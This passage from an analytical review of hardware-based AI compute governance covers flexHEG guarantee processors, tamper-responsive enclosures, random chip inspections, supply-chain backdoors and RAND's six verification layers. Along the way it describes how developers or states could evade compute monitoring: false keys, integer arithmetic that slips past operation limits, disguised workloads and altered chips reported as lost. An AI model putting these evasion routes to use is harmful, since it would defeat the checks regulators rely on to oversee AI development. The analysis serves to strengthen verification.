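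An operator who handed out a false public key could do more damage. If the guarantee processors received an ordinary computer's key labeled as another flexHEG device's key, they would encrypt their session keys for that computer. It could then read their traffic, possibly including the weights of a valuable model. If the processors also accepted data from the computer, it could send them the results of an earlier training run with a log that showed almost no operations. The final certificate would then have a genuine signature but understate the total number of operations.

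The operator could also prevent a developer from forming a cluster by refusing approval. Even if it never abused this power, the operator would build up a record of every large cluster, which a rival company or government might want to steal.

A local table of public keys would remove the need for approval, but not the risk of false keys. Several organisations could instead share control of approvals, with the same trade-off between forgery and obstruction as for rule updates.

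### Rules that permit too much

A certificate can be accurate and still mislead if the rule behind it is badly written. Even if the counters work, the auditors are honest and the guarantee processor checks exactly what the rule requires, the developer may have found a harmful activity that the rule allows.

Suppose a rule limits training to 10^26 floating-point operations, the usual kind of arithmetic in AI training, and doesn't count integer operations. If a developer found a way to do much of the training with integers, the guarantee processor would correctly certify a small number of floating-point operations for a very large training run. The 100 accelerators that worked on one problem are another example, if the rule covers only work that led to a message.

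Volkswagen's emissions scandal shows how narrow rules can fail. The cars' software recognised the conditions of the official test and reduced emissions while it lasted. The testing equipment measured those emissions correctly, but the results were a poor indication of how much the cars polluted on the road.

Inspectors who open an enclosure after this kind of failure will find nothing wrong with the hardware, and a firmware patch won't help if the firmware follows the rule correctly. The organisations that approve rule changes have to agree on new wording instead, and the developer may reasonably argue that its earlier work was legal.

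Rules about the type of work are harder to write than limits on the number of operations. A classifier might detect reinforcement learning, for instance, from patterns in memory and network use. Developers could add irrelevant calculations to disguise the work, as O'Gara and colleagues note, or divide it among several data centres. Petrie and Aarne add that an overt adversary could keep changing a forbidden job until the classifier accepted it. These changes might make the job less efficient, so even an imperfect classifier could be worthwhile.

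Keeping the classifier secret would make it harder to fool, but secrecy is hard to maintain against a state and conflicts with the goal of a design that everyone can inspect. Petrie and Aarne suggest saving records of past work and rechecking them whenever the classifier improves. This would help deter a covert adversary, which would have to worry about detection by every future version, but would do little to deter one that had already broken the rules openly.

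After a false alarm, a developer might have to reveal trade secrets to show that its work was lawful. It could instead construct a small, harmless example that triggers the same error, but this wouldn't prove that the original work was lawful.

### Grades for counts, auditors and approvals

The grades below apply to Petrie and Aarne's discussions of workload checks, encrypted clusters and threats, and to O'Gara and colleagues' discussions of workload reports, cluster configuration and secure meters.

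| Trust assumption | Petrie and Aarne | O'Gara and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Local operation count | Named only | Examined |
| Auditor of outside data | Named only | Unmentioned |
| Public record of the data's age | Named only | Unmentioned |
| Cluster approval system | Named only | Named only |
| Other devices in the cluster | Examined | Examined |
| The wording of the rule | Examined | Examined |

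Petrie and Aarne state that they assume an accurate local count and offer several ways to obtain one, but they don't examine how an incorrect count would affect the certificate. For outside data, they explain why an auditor is necessary and what the auditor would sign, but not what happens if the signed statement is false. O'Gara and colleagues mention that an attacker might send chips unauthorised instructions to raise a limit on cluster size. They describe the body that sets the limit as trusted and don't discuss in that section what happens if it fails.

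### Prototypes and development plans

In August 2024, Petrie and colleagues reported that work had begun on a proof of concept made from off-the-shelf parts. Each unit was to cost less than $5,000, mostly for the AI processor, and they did not intend it to meet all the security requirements. Petrie and Aarne mention a prototype that uses high-resolution power measurements, but give no results. The prototype measures power from outside the accelerator, so it doesn't test whether an interlock can handle the accelerator's data without slowing the accelerator down.

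Two papers from June 2025 describe much of the work as still to be done. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls flexHEG an early-stage project whose details remain undecided. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, the first part of the flexHEG series, recommends research on an open-source guarantee processor and on reliable ways to check workloads locally.

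The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, published a proposal for a three-year programme, costing about $30 million, to build a mature prototype that works in a realistic environment. Companies would then develop the design for production. The proposal's author also worked on the flexHEG series, so the proposal isn't an independent judgement that the design is feasible.

Petrie and Aarne give a wider range of $10 million to $100 million. In April 2025, they estimated that deployment could take two to four years if the new parts were easy to combine with existing hardware, and longer if accelerator designers had to build them in. They wanted the system ready by 2027 so that it could go into the large data centres planned for this decade, but only their shortest estimate would meet that date.

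## Tamper protection, inspection and manufacture

A guarantee processor can only check the data that reaches it. If an owner opened the case and altered the connection to the accelerator, the processor might keep signing certificates for work it had never checked. Licence meters and device identity keys have the same weakness, so every mechanism needs protection that prevents tampering, or at least reveals it. Every mechanism also needs honest designers and factories, because an enclosure can't protect against a flaw that was there before it was sealed.

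O'Gara and colleagues describe hardware that shows tampering (tamper-evident) or reacts to it (tamper-responsive), and they distinguish two levels of resistance. Tamper-resistant hardware costs more to break than some relevant attackers can afford, and tamper-proof hardware would defeat all of them. In *Part III* of the flexHEG series, Aarne and Petrie (2025) do not expect the first enclosures to be tamper-proof against someone with unrestricted access, so they also want random inspections.

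### Enclosures that show tampering or react to it

An enclosure can surround one chip, a circuit board, a rack of accelerators or even a whole data centre. The simplest kind only has to show that somebody opened it. Petrie and Aarne suggest borrowing seals and round-the-clock cameras from nuclear monitoring, and data centres typically have the cameras already. Some Cold War seals could apparently be defeated, but Petrie and Aarne think it would be hard to defeat the seals on a large fraction of a data centre's accelerators without anyone noticing. They estimate that adapting existing methods to AI hardware would take 2 to 10 person-years.

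A tamper-responsive enclosure has to detect the intrusion itself. One method is a sensing mesh, a long conductor that winds back and forth through the walls. A circuit continuously measures the mesh's resistance or capacitance, which changes if someone cuts or drills through the conductor. Another method fills the enclosure with radio waves and monitors how they reflect. Petrie and Aarne cite a prototype of this method, which researchers have tested only with metal probes. Other sensors can detect lasers, radiation, abnormal voltages and sudden changes in temperature. If several sensors can each trigger the response independently, an attacker can't prevent it by disabling just one of them.

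Deleting data and keys is enough to protect secrets, but an enclosure that enforces a rule about future use has to disable the chip permanently. Petrie and Aarne describe three ways to do this.

| Response | Effect on the chip | What the designer would have to change |
|---|---|---|
| Charged capacitors | A surge of voltage destroys critical circuits | Simple additions around the chip, which could suit existing models |
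| Antifuses | Thousands or millions of tiny connections close permanently, and the chip can't work with them closed | The chip itself, from the design stage |
| Reactive material | A small electrical pulse ignites a layer on the chip's surface, and the heat destroys it | The chip's surface; this method is more experimental |

All three need power at the moment of the intrusion, but an attacker may prefer to open a chip that has been unplugged for months. O'Gara and colleagues suggest a battery inside the enclosure and a continuous power supply during shipping, like that used for refrigerated containers. To stop an attacker from waiting for the battery to run down, the enclosure could trigger its response when the battery is almost empty. This would also destroy a spare chip that an honest owner had left in a warehouse for too long.

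False alarms would also be expensive. If each enclosure gave one false alarm every ten years, a site with 10,000 enclosures would lose about 1,000 chips a year, or nearly three a day, and each loss might interrupt a training run. A designer can reduce the losses by making the sensors less sensitive, but this makes it easier for a careful intruder to avoid detection. False alarms from tamper-evident seals are much less expensive because they require only an investigation.

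### Keys derived from the enclosure

An enclosure can protect an unpowered chip without a battery if the enclosure's physical irregularities produce the key that the chip needs. O'Gara and colleagues describe a version of this approach.

1. At startup, a circuit measures the electrical properties of the enclosure.
2. It computes a key from the measurements.
3. The chip uses the key to decrypt information that it can't run without.
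4. The circuit then switches to monitoring the enclosure, and deletes the key and the decrypted information if the measurements change.

Cutting through the wall while the power was off would change the measurements, so the next startup would produce the wrong key. Active monitoring is still necessary while the chip is running. Petrie and Aarne say deriving the key might take seconds, whereas some attacks require a response within milliseconds.

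The key's usefulness depends on what it protects. If it protects the secret used to sign attestations, a chip whose enclosure has been broken can still compute but can no longer sign them. This is enough for verification, because other parties can refuse to trust a chip that has stopped producing attestations.

A key used only for certificates would not stop an owner who no longer cares about them. To do that, the key would have to encrypt the chip's firmware or the finely tuned settings that its circuits need. Petrie and Aarne warn that one leaked copy of the firmware could then unlock many chips. Giving every chip different settings would help only until the procedure for calculating them leaked. The strength of each chip's tamper protection therefore matters less than how many people at the manufacturer have access to an unencrypted copy.

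### Heat and repairs

Makers of cryptographic modules have used secure enclosures for decades, but those modules produce little heat. An Nvidia B200 produces up to 1,200 watts. If the enclosure sits between the chip and its cooling plate, it must be very thin and conduct heat very well. If it surrounds the cooling plate as well, something has to carry the heat out through the enclosure wall.

For air cooling, Petrie and Aarne suggest covering the enclosure's openings with metallised foam, which lets air through but leaves no straight path inside. Radio sensors could detect changes in the foam's shape. For liquid cooling, the pipes could pass through the enclosure wall, or a closed loop inside could transfer its heat to a second loop outside. The closed loop leaves fewer openings to defend, but if its pump failed, somebody would have to open the enclosure or discard everything in it.

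Repairs may be harder to accommodate than cooling. Petrie and Aarne would prefer an enclosure that nobody can open once it is closed, but accelerators fail often. They cite Meta's training of Llama 3 on 16,000 H100s, which was interrupted 466 times in 54 days. Meta attributed 78% of the unexpected interruptions to confirmed hardware problems, so hardware caused at most about 360 of the interruptions, equivalent to about 15% of the GPUs having a fault each year. If every fault required a repair inside the enclosure, technicians would have to open an enclosure around 72 GPUs about once a month.

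The true rate would be lower, because a restart fixes some faults and others affect equipment outside the enclosure. But even at a fraction of that rate, technicians would have many legitimate reasons to break seals. If 15% of seals were broken each year, a site with 10,000 individually sealed GPUs would have 1,500 legitimate breaks, among which 100 alterations could be hidden. Protection would then depend as much on whoever issues the replacement seals and watches the repairs as on the seals themselves.

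Spare GPUs inside a sealed rack would reduce the need for repairs. Spares work better in Nvidia's NVL72, where GPUs communicate through central switches, than in the grid that connects Google's chips, where one failed device disrupts the routing. A larger enclosure is also easier to develop because it doesn't have to fit closely around a particular chip. But it has more surface to defend, and an intruder who gets through it reaches every accelerator inside.

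### How strong current enclosures are

Petrie and Aarne found no figure in public research for what it would cost a nation-state to compromise one of the best current enclosures, though they think a nation-state likely could. In April 2025, only four devices, sold by IBM and Private Machines, had the highest rating under FIPS 140, the US government standard for cryptographic modules. Nobody had publicly broken any of the four, although researchers had broken an older IBM module. Both companies publish little about how their enclosures work, so the lack of a known break may be partly because few outsiders have been able to study them. Petrie and Aarne suggest that governments with classified knowledge of hardware security may be better able to judge.

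Even a reliable figure for those modules might not apply to AI chips. O'Gara and colleagues note that much of the research on hardware security concerns smart cards and small, low-power processors. Designers would have to provide openings for heat and access for repairs, both of which could lower the cost of an attack. The labour of taking apart and rebuilding thousands of devices does not seem to be a serious obstacle. Reports in November 2023 described assembly lines that converted consumer graphics cards for use in AI data centres, although those cards had no secure enclosures.

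Attacks may also get cheaper during a chip's life, because the microscopes and ion beams used to examine and edit circuits are falling in price. O'Gara and colleagues argue that frequent replacement would help: if accelerators last around three years and each generation fixes the flaws of the previous one, attackers have to keep starting again. This assumes owners retire their chips on schedule. Petrie and Aarne think AI developers may still be using this decade's hardware after 2030, which would give attackers more time.

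### Inspecting a random sample

A tamper-evident enclosure is useful only if someone inspects it. Suppose a company has secretly altered 100 of its 10,000 chips, and inspectors choose 300 chips (3%) at random. Each altered chip has a 97% chance of not being chosen, so the chance that inspectors miss all 100 is approximately 0.97^100, or about 5%. They therefore have about a 95% chance of examining at least one altered chip.

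They might not recognise it. If *f* is the fraction of chips inspected, *d* the chance that an inspection reveals an alteration, and *m* the number of altered chips, the chance of finding at least one is approximately

1 − (1 − *fd*)^*m*.

| Altered chips | Inspections that recognise an alteration | Chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | All | 95% |
| 100 | Half | 78% |
| 10 | All | 26% |
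| 1 | All | 3% |
| 100, all reported lost | All | 0% |

The 78% figure assumes that inspectors miss alterations independently. But a company would probably alter all its chips in the same way, so inspectors would recognise either every altered chip they examine or none of them. If there is an even chance that their method can't detect that kind of alteration, the chance of discovery is half of 95%, or about 48%, and inspecting more chips cannot raise it above 50%. Adding a second method of inspection would help more than inspecting more chips.

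Random inspections are much better at protecting rules that an owner can evade only by altering many chips. Inspecting 300 of a company's 10,000 chips would probably catch it if it had modified 100 to escape licensing, but would probably miss a single chip modified to steal a valuable model. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of ten altered chips, inspectors would need to examine about 2,600.

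### The people and records behind the sample

The calculation assumes that the inspectors are honest, that the owner can't influence their choice of chips, and that the inventory is complete.

One dishonest inspector does limited damage if the work is well divided. If ten inspectors each examine 30 chips and one of them reports nothing, the chance of discovery falls only from 95% to about 94%. But if the dishonest inspector leads the team and writes the only report, the chance falls to zero. Aarne and Petrie suggest that an international body could carry out oversight, with member states supplying or monitoring its staff, or that each major state could do so independently. Rival states have a reason to check one another's findings, though they may also make false accusations.

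An owner who learned in advance which chips had been selected could replace or hide the altered ones. Inspectors need to choose the chips shortly before examining them, using random numbers that the owner can't predict. A host might also try to delay access to one room while offering another. Aarne and Petrie propose further checks to make last-minute changes harder, such as tamper-resistant cameras and logs in which each device records when it was switched off. The owner would have to explain why a device was off, but genuine repairs are so common that the owner might easily find a false explanation.

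The inventory may be the easiest to manipulate. A company could take 100 chips to another building, alter them there and tell the regulator that they were lost. Inspectors who sampled the remaining 9,900 at random would not find them. Reporting the chips as failed might arouse less suspicion. Aarne and Petrie therefore want owners to dispose of failed devices verifiably, for instance by sending them to a trusted facility for destruction. The facility must actually destroy them, because a dishonest employee could otherwise sell working chips that no longer appear in any inventory.

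A regulator could also limit how many chips an owner may lose, or treat every missing chip as altered. Either rule would put more of the burden on honest owners, but both sides can at least see how many chips are missing.

### Flaws added during design or manufacture

A state that helps to design the monitoring hardware could leave weaknesses in it to exploit later. Besides a weak enclosure, Petrie and Aarne mention an unintended electrical connection inside an interlock.

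Aarne and Petrie compare the risk that a state might hide a weakness in an enclosure's design with the longstanding suspicion that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two encryption standards. Weaknesses in an enclosure might be harder to find, since engineers can't prove the strength of a wall the way they can sometimes prove that software follows its specification. Aarne and Petrie recommend that states develop a new enclosure together and justify every design choice to one another. A state that wanted an unusual shape or material would then have to explain why the alternatives were worse.

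If states can't cooperate that closely, each bloc could design and make the enclosures for the other bloc's chips. The designer would want a strong enclosure because its rival would own the chips inside. The designer might still leave itself a way in, but would need access to its rival's data centres to use it. Aarne and Petrie don't recommend this arrangement for guarantee processors, because a deliberate flaw in the licensing functions could let one bloc restrict the other's chips.

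If a factory adds the guarantee processor to a finished accelerator, someone could divert part of the shipment before it reaches that factory. The diverted accelerators would have neither a seal nor a guarantee processor, and an inventory that began with the retrofitted devices would not list them. Petrie and Aarne note that diversion is harder when the guarantee processor is part of the accelerator chip, because the same masks produce both. But integrating it this way is slower than retrofitting, and they roughly estimate that adding the necessary changes to all the leading accelerator designs could take one to four years.

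An attacker might also compromise a whole production run. *The Die is Cast* (Levine, 2020) sorts such attacks by when they occur. During design, someone can tamper with the specification, a circuit block bought from another company, or the software that turns a design into a physical layout. During fabrication, someone can replace a mask or change the chemicals that give transistors their properties. After fabrication, someone can edit circuits, add components to the board, or run tests that fail to reveal the flaw. No software update can remove a malicious circuit, so the owner has to replace the hardware.

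The supply chain offers many opportunities for this. Levine reports that a semiconductor company can have more than 16,000 suppliers. In 2011, the US Government Accountability Office created a fictitious company and asked for quotes on military-grade chips with invented part numbers. Vendors in China made at least 40 offers, and several supplied parts. The investigation showed that some sellers will supply a part that can't be genuine, but it concerned counterfeits bought online and isn't evidence that anyone could compromise a leading chip factory.

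Aarne and Petrie propose several layers of oversight for the factories that make guarantee processors.

- Factory machines could require authorisation from the international body before they made a different design.
- A separate organisation would test every guarantee processor, and a random process would decide which facility tested which chips.
- Each major bloc would have a representative on site, backed by cameras and background checks.
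- Customers would receive a random mixture of devices, so that nobody could arrange to buy a compromised batch.
- Examiners would test about one finished device in 1,000 much more thoroughly.

Aarne and Petrie calculate a 63% chance that examiners would discover a batch of 1,000 compromised devices at the last stage. The formula in their footnote gives the chance that examiners select at least one such device, though the footnote describes it as the chance that they select none. The result assumes that examiners recognise every compromised device they select. Aarne and Petrie suggest reserving expensive steps, such as detailed imaging, for a random subset of the sample. If examiners imaged one in ten of the selected devices and only imaging could reveal the flaw, the chance of discovery would fall to about 10%.

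Aarne and Petrie argue that an attacker would have to defeat several largely independent layers. This is persuasive for an attack on one machine or one batch, but less so for a flaw in the approved design, because the chips would be made exactly to that design and would therefore pass testing and match it in the images.

### Comparing chips with a published design

If an attacker has altered every chip in a production run, inspectors can sample any of them to look for the flaw, but it is hard to know what an unaltered chip should look like. Petrie and Aarne's proposal to scan random chips therefore depends on comparing them with the published design. Levine calls the trusted version the "golden" copy and points out that circuit blocks from outside suppliers have none, so testers have to look for unexpected components or signals instead.

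Publishing the design helps with this, but an examiner cannot directly compare a finished chip with the design that people can read. Engineers describe what a circuit should do in a specialised language. Software converts that description into a layout of transistors and wires, which the foundry, the factory that fabricates the chip, uses to prepare its masks. The examiner has to compare the chip with this layout. If the conversion software added a malicious circuit, the comparison would not reveal it, because the circuit would be in both.

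Whoever holds the reference image, or the layout it comes from, could therefore alter the reference to hide a flaw or to make sound chips appear compromised. Several states could keep their own copies and compare them, which would reveal a later change to any single copy. They would have to repeat the conversion themselves, preferably with different software, to catch a flaw it introduced. Because different programs produce different layouts, the states would need to check that the circuits were equivalent rather than just compare the files.

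*Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* lists open-source design software and foundries that would let outsiders inspect more of this process. The foundries use older manufacturing processes with nominal sizes of 90 to 180 nanometres, far larger than those of current AI chips. A small, separate guarantee processor could perhaps be made this way. A guarantee processor inside the accelerator would have to use the accelerator's advanced process, and a separate one might need it too if it had to be powerful enough to recheck part of the accelerator's work.

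Detailed imaging usually destroys the chip, so examiners can't inspect the one a customer will use, only others from the same production run. *Research Directions* suggests a "cut-and-choose" procedure, in which examiners destroy a random selection and accept the rest if the selection passes. X-ray methods may eventually scan chips without damaging them, but the paper quotes an assessment that this research was still at an early stage. Even a perfect image of the wiring might not reveal a chemical change in the transistors. Levine concludes that there was no sure way to tell whether anyone had tampered with a chip.

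### Configurable chips and processors that vote

A field-programmable gate array (FPGA) is a chip with a regular grid of circuits that its user connects after manufacture. Outsiders can audit the configuration, and Petrie and Aarne add that the regular structure may make physical changes easier to notice. A malicious factory also wouldn't know in advance which circuits would perform which task, especially if users chose at random among equivalent configurations.

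This moves much of the trust from the factory to the configuration. Someone has to convert the public design into the file the FPGA loads, and someone else has to make sure each device loads the right file. A flaw in the conversion software could affect every device, as it could with an ordinary chip, but a corrected configuration could fix the devices without new hardware. The circuits that load the configuration are fixed at manufacture, so they would still need inspection. Configurable circuits could also simplify the response to tampering. O'Gara and colleagues suggest keeping sensitive functions in the configuration and deleting it if someone breaks into the device.

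If a device has three guarantee processors that vote, one compromised processor can't produce a false certificate on its own. As an invented example, suppose each processor has an independent 5% chance of containing a backdoor that the same attacker can use. The chance that at least two have one is

3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ ≈ 0.7%.

If the three processors also share a foundry or a design program with a 2% chance of compromise, the total rises to about 2.7%, and most of the risk then comes from the shared supplier. This is a realistic concern because TSMC makes so many of the world's advanced chips. Petrie and Aarne specify different manufacturers, but don't discuss whether those companies might use the same foundry, design software or circuit blocks. According to Levine, a leading supplier's blocks can appear in tens of billions of chips a year.

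The processors also run the same instructions, so a mistake in the program would make all three give the same wrong answer. The part that counts their votes must also be trusted. Aarne and Petrie recognise this problem in their design with a processor from each of two blocs, where both blocs have to trust the enclosure around the part that compares the outputs. They suggest several nested enclosures, each from a different bloc. The duplication might raise the cost of security from 5% to 10% of the AI chip's cost, which they think would be tolerable, but each additional enclosure would also have to let heat out.

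O'Gara and colleagues propose varying designs between chips as well as within them. If accelerators had many different designs, an attacker who defeated one could unlock only a fraction of the total. But auditors would have to examine every design and keep a separate reference image for each. With a fixed budget, they might examine each one less thoroughly.

### Open questions about components

An enclosure that keeps intruders out still depends on the parts inside it. O'Gara and colleagues review the components that governance mechanisms would need and identify research questions for each.

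| Component | Possible use | What remains to be worked out |
|---|---|---|
| Cryptographic module | Keeps a key and signs messages | How to prevent anyone from extracting the key, and how much of the module engineers can formally prove correct |
| Trusted execution environment | Runs checks in private | How much of the chip it must observe, and how environments on many GPUs can produce one report |
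| Monotonic counter, which can only go up | Records used licences | How to save the latest value if an attacker chooses when the power fails |
| Secure meter | Counts operations or data | How to carry the readings to other parts of the chip without alteration |
| Secure memory | Stores keys and licences | How to limit access to one component and keep the contents intact |
| Real-time clock | Makes licences expire | How to stop an owner from changing its speed through temperature or the power supply |
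| Offline power source | Keeps the sensors running | How to supply power during shipping and storage and prevent removal of the battery |

Saving a usage counter to flash memory after every change would protect it from a sudden power cut, but flash is slow and wears out with frequent writing. If the counter were saved only once an hour, an owner could cut the power after 59 minutes and erase the record of that use. O'Gara and colleagues suggest combining hourly saves with a capacitor that stores enough energy to write the final value when the power fails. The enclosure would then have to protect the capacitor too.

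They call for tests of existing components, which may be difficult without chip designers' cooperation, so they suggest that researchers could begin with FPGAs. Tests on FPGAs would reveal some weaknesses in a design but provide less evidence about a finished accelerator, whose heat, speed and packaging are very different.

### Grades for inspectors, records and factories

The grades below apply to Petrie and Aarne's discussions of hardware, threats and future projects; Aarne and Petrie's discussion of an internationally trustworthy system; and O'Gara and colleagues' discussions of tampering and components.

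| Trust assumption | Petrie and Aarne (*Part II*) | Aarne and Petrie (*Part III*) | O'Gara and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-site inspectors | Named only | Named only | Named only |
| Maintenance staff | Examined | Unmentioned | Named only |
| Inventory of chips | Examined | Examined | Named only |
| Reference image or layout | Named only | Named only | Unmentioned |
| Foundry | Examined | Examined | Named only |

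O'Gara and colleagues warn that on-site inspections can only be so thorough, but none of the three documents explains what would happen if an inspector at a data centre lied. Aarne and Petrie come closest, because they consider a compromised testing facility during production and propose random assignment as a defence. Petrie and Aarne get their grade for maintenance staff because they briefly recommend controlling access, so that nobody can use a repair to disguise tampering. Both flexHEG papers explain how a dishonest factory could add a backdoor and offer several ways to find it. Those methods compare a chip with its expected design, but neither paper discusses who would keep the reference copy or what an altered copy could conceal.

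## Trusted parties that recur across the mechanisms

Suppose a regulator wants to confirm that a chip is in Malaysia, holds a valid licence and has stayed below its computing limit. Landmark servers supply the location, the chip's firmware enforces the licence, and a guarantee processor certifies the operation count. These three mechanisms rely on many of the same people and records, so one failure could make all three results wrong, and their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears.

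### What one claim depends on

The list below assumes that the regulator renews licences only for chips that recently passed a location check, and that inspectors examine a random sample of seals. Parties in bold appear under more than one part of the claim.

- The chip is in Malaysia.
  - Chip 4471 answered the server, and a decoy did not.
    - **The chipmaker** kept no copy of the chip's private key.
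    - **The key directory** lists the right public key.
    - **The custodians of the firmware-signing key** signed no version that exposes the private key.
  - The reply took as long as the record shows.
    - **The landmark operator** timed it honestly.
    - The cloud provider keeps the landmark server where it says it does.
  - Nobody has moved the key to another device.
    - **The inspectors** would have reported a broken seal.
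    - **The inventory** includes the chip, so they could have selected it.
- The chip holds a valid licence.
  - The regulator had good reason to renew it.
    - **The landmark operator** supplied a true location.
    - **The key directory** let the regulator check that the chip had used its last licence.
    - **The inventory** names the rightful owner.
  - Only the regulator could have signed it.
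    - The custodians of the licence-signing key kept that key safe.
  - The chip will stop when the licence runs out.
    - **The chipmaker** wrote firmware that enforces the licence.
    - **The custodians of the firmware-signing key** signed no version that ignores it.
    - **The clock** or meter in the chip runs correctly.
    - **The inspectors** would have noticed an altered meter.
- The chip stayed below its computing limit.
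  - The count is right.
    - **The chipmaker** described the chip's counters and top speed accurately.
    - **The custodians of the firmware-signing key** signed no version that falsifies the counters.
    - **The clock** shows correctly when the counting period began and ended.
  - The count includes work done elsewhere.
    - **The key directory** identified the other chips in the cluster.
    - The auditor of outside data told the truth.
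    - **The inventory** omits no chips that shared the work.
    - **The inspectors** would have found altered connections between chips.

Of the seven parties in bold, five support all three parts of the claim. The landmark operator and the clock each support two.

The damage from a failure depends on which trusted party fails. A false entry in the key directory affects one chip, a corrupt inspector affects the sites they visit, and a stolen firmware-signing key affects every chip of the model whose firmware it signs.

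A clerical error can also harm an honest owner. If a clerk enters the wrong public key for chip 4471, the chip fails its location check and can't prove that it used its last licence. Other chips in its cluster encrypt their data for a key that chip 4471 doesn't have. That one error gives the regulator three findings against the owner.

### The chipmaker's combined roles

Nvidia already fills many of these roles. It sells the chip, provides the root of trust behind the chip's certificate, signs the firmware and maintains the list of approved versions. It also uses Fleet Intelligence to estimate where chips are and to receive the reports. If passed, the Chip Security Act would require Nvidia to tell the government when it suspects one of its own customers.

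Suppose a thief used a chipmaker's signing key to release firmware with a hidden flaw. The flaw might let another device answer as chip 4471, keep the chip running without a licence and lower its operation count. If the thief could also alter the list of approved versions, which the same company maintains, attestation would not detect the firmware. The regulator would see all three checks pass and might treat each result as confirming the others.

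A guarantee processor from a different company, with its own signing key, would make this harder, but it might still have to rely on the accelerator's counters.

Besides theft, the roles could fail together if a government ordered the company to sign something, or if an engineer made the same mistake in several checks.

The architecture that CNAS sketched in January 2024 would concentrate the checks inside the chip as well. A single hardened security module would confirm that the firmware was up to date and, where required, that the chip had a current licence, and would block the chip if either check failed. This would force owners to install security fixes, which would help with the problem of old firmware. But whoever signed the updates could change the checks on every chip, and no owner could refuse. The report's summary says that the licence key would come from "the manufacturer (or a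 regulator)" and doesn't compare the two.

Some roles would be easy to separate, since other organisations could run the landmark servers and receive the reports without any change to the chip. Firmware approval is harder to move, because the chip has to accept a different signing key.

A new institution could also end up with too many roles. The international body that Aarne and Petrie propose would standardise the flexHEG design, decide which chips the rules covered, oversee production, and keep a registry of chip factories, chips and data centres. It would have no sales to protect, but anyone who gained control of it could influence the design, the factory checks and the registry together. Aarne and Petrie expect national intelligence agencies to look for violations independently, which would provide some outside evidence.

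### Six layers of verification

The most developed answer to shared dependencies comes from Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper based on a literature review and 18 expert interviews. They propose six "largely independent" layers of verification. Each layer is a set of similar mechanisms that could, if fully built, check compliance without the others. To do so, it has to establish four things:

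1. The owner's declared work happened as described.
2. That work complied with the rules.
3. Known data centres did no other large-scale work.
4. There are no large hidden data centres.

Only one layer relies on security features inside the AI chip. Two use devices separate from the chip: network taps, which record data passing between chips, and sensors, which measure quantities such as power use. The other three rely on people, through whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence.

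Baker and colleagues want alternatives to on-chip security for several reasons. The same chip does the work and checks it, so a more secure design can delay or slow the whole product. Hardware flaws may also be impossible to patch, and Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. A separate monitoring device can be simpler, come from a supplier the verifier trusts, and be installed in an existing data centre.

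The separate devices also have problems. A tap on a server's network connection might receive 100 GB per second, enough to fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds, so it could keep only a sample. Baker and colleagues say that proving from those records that a cluster ran only its declared program is an unsolved problem. They class flexHEGs with the network taps, so the guarantee processor in the example belongs to a different layer from the chip's own security features.

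With sensors, the verifier tries to account for all the time that the chips were running. In one version of the method,

chip-hours accounted for = declared operations / (top speed per hour × share of top speed used).

As an invented example, suppose 10,000 chips run for 1,000 hours, or 10 million chip-hours. Each chip can perform 10^15 operations per second, or 3.6 × 10^18 per hour, and the verifier assumes that efficient training uses half of that. Declared work of 1.8 × 10^25 operations would then account for all the chip-hours. An honest owner whose software used only 40% of the top speed would declare 1.44 × 10^25, and a fifth of the chip-hours would look suspicious. Real use varies from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the work and the hardware, so the result depends heavily on the share the verifier assumes.

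The personnel layers need little new technology. In the papers on three prominent models, Baker and colleagues counted 287 people credited for GPT-4 (excluding Microsoft's staff), 529 for Llama 3 and 1,254 for Gemini. They suggest requiring relevant employees to visit an office that the verifier controls, so that a whistleblower wouldn't stand out. However, a government might confine a violation to a small, loyal group, and AI systems may reduce how many engineers a project needs.

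### What the layers still share

Verification can still depend on the chipmaker even when the verifier ignores the chip's security features. The sensor calculation, for example, requires the chip's top speed. If the chipmaker understated that speed by a fifth, declared work of 1.44 × 10^25 operations would appear to fill all 10 million chip-hours. At the assumed efficiency, the owner could secretly perform another 3.6 × 10^24 operations. Baker and colleagues recognise that a designer might publish false specifications. They suggest comparing new chips with known ones, or scanning the circuits to work out the speed directly.

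The tap and sensor layers also share the computers that analyse their data. Baker and colleagues propose "trusted clusters", where the verifier secures the machines and the owner controls what information leaves the building. These clusters would rerun samples of the declared work. If they used the same type of chip as the owner, a backdoor in that chip could corrupt the test too. The owner could convert the software to run on other hardware, but this takes work and the results may not match exactly. According to one interviewee, emulating an AI chip on other hardware would cost around 10,000 times as much as running it, so emulation would be practical only for very small tests.

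Inventories are harder to avoid. To rule out hidden data centres, the technical layers either track chips from the factory to disposal or use hardware that blocks forbidden work. But that hardware protects only after someone has found the chip factories, and perhaps the older clusters that lack it. Baker and colleagues therefore call the hardware only partly redundant. By their reasoning, a violator will choose whichever of the four tasks is easiest to defeat, so a weakness in the search for hidden chips could undermine excellent checks on known ones.

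Several layers would also rely on inspectors to check seals on the monitoring devices, examine samples of chips and visit suspected sites. If the same team did all of this, a corrupt team leader could weaken the on-chip, tap and sensor layers together.

The personnel layers depend least on the chipmaker. An employee who knows that a certificate is false can report it even if every signature is valid. One interviewee with manufacturing experience said that many people at the manufacturer would normally know about a change to an existing chip design. Far fewer people might know about a stolen signing key. The three personnel layers also rely partly on the same potential sources, so a group small and loyal enough to avoid exposure through the whistleblower programme might also avoid it in the interviews.

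The proposal is more useful for treaties than for export control. It aims to verify work by thousands of chips over several months, so it wouldn't confirm where a particular chip is. A smuggler's shell company is also unlikely to send its staff to meet a regulator, although intelligence agencies could investigate it without its cooperation.

Baker and colleagues go further than the other analyses in doubting the chipmaker. They consider a government effort in which designers, manufacturers, cloud providers and users all collude against the verifier. Several computer security experts told them this differed from their usual threat models. The vendor normally approves firmware, but Baker and colleagues think it may be feasible to revoke the vendor's key and give this authority to the verifier. The two sides could also produce the reference values for approved firmware together. These measures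 would deal with a dishonest vendor, but the verifier's new signing key would also need protection, and Baker and colleagues don't discuss who should hold it.

### Grades for the recurring parties

The CNAS grades below apply to the summary of its January 2024 report, and the RAND grades to Baker and colleagues. The IAPS grades apply to its requirements for location checks, and the flexHEG grades to *Part II* and *Part III*. A dash means that the mechanism doesn't use the party or that the graded text doesn't cover it.

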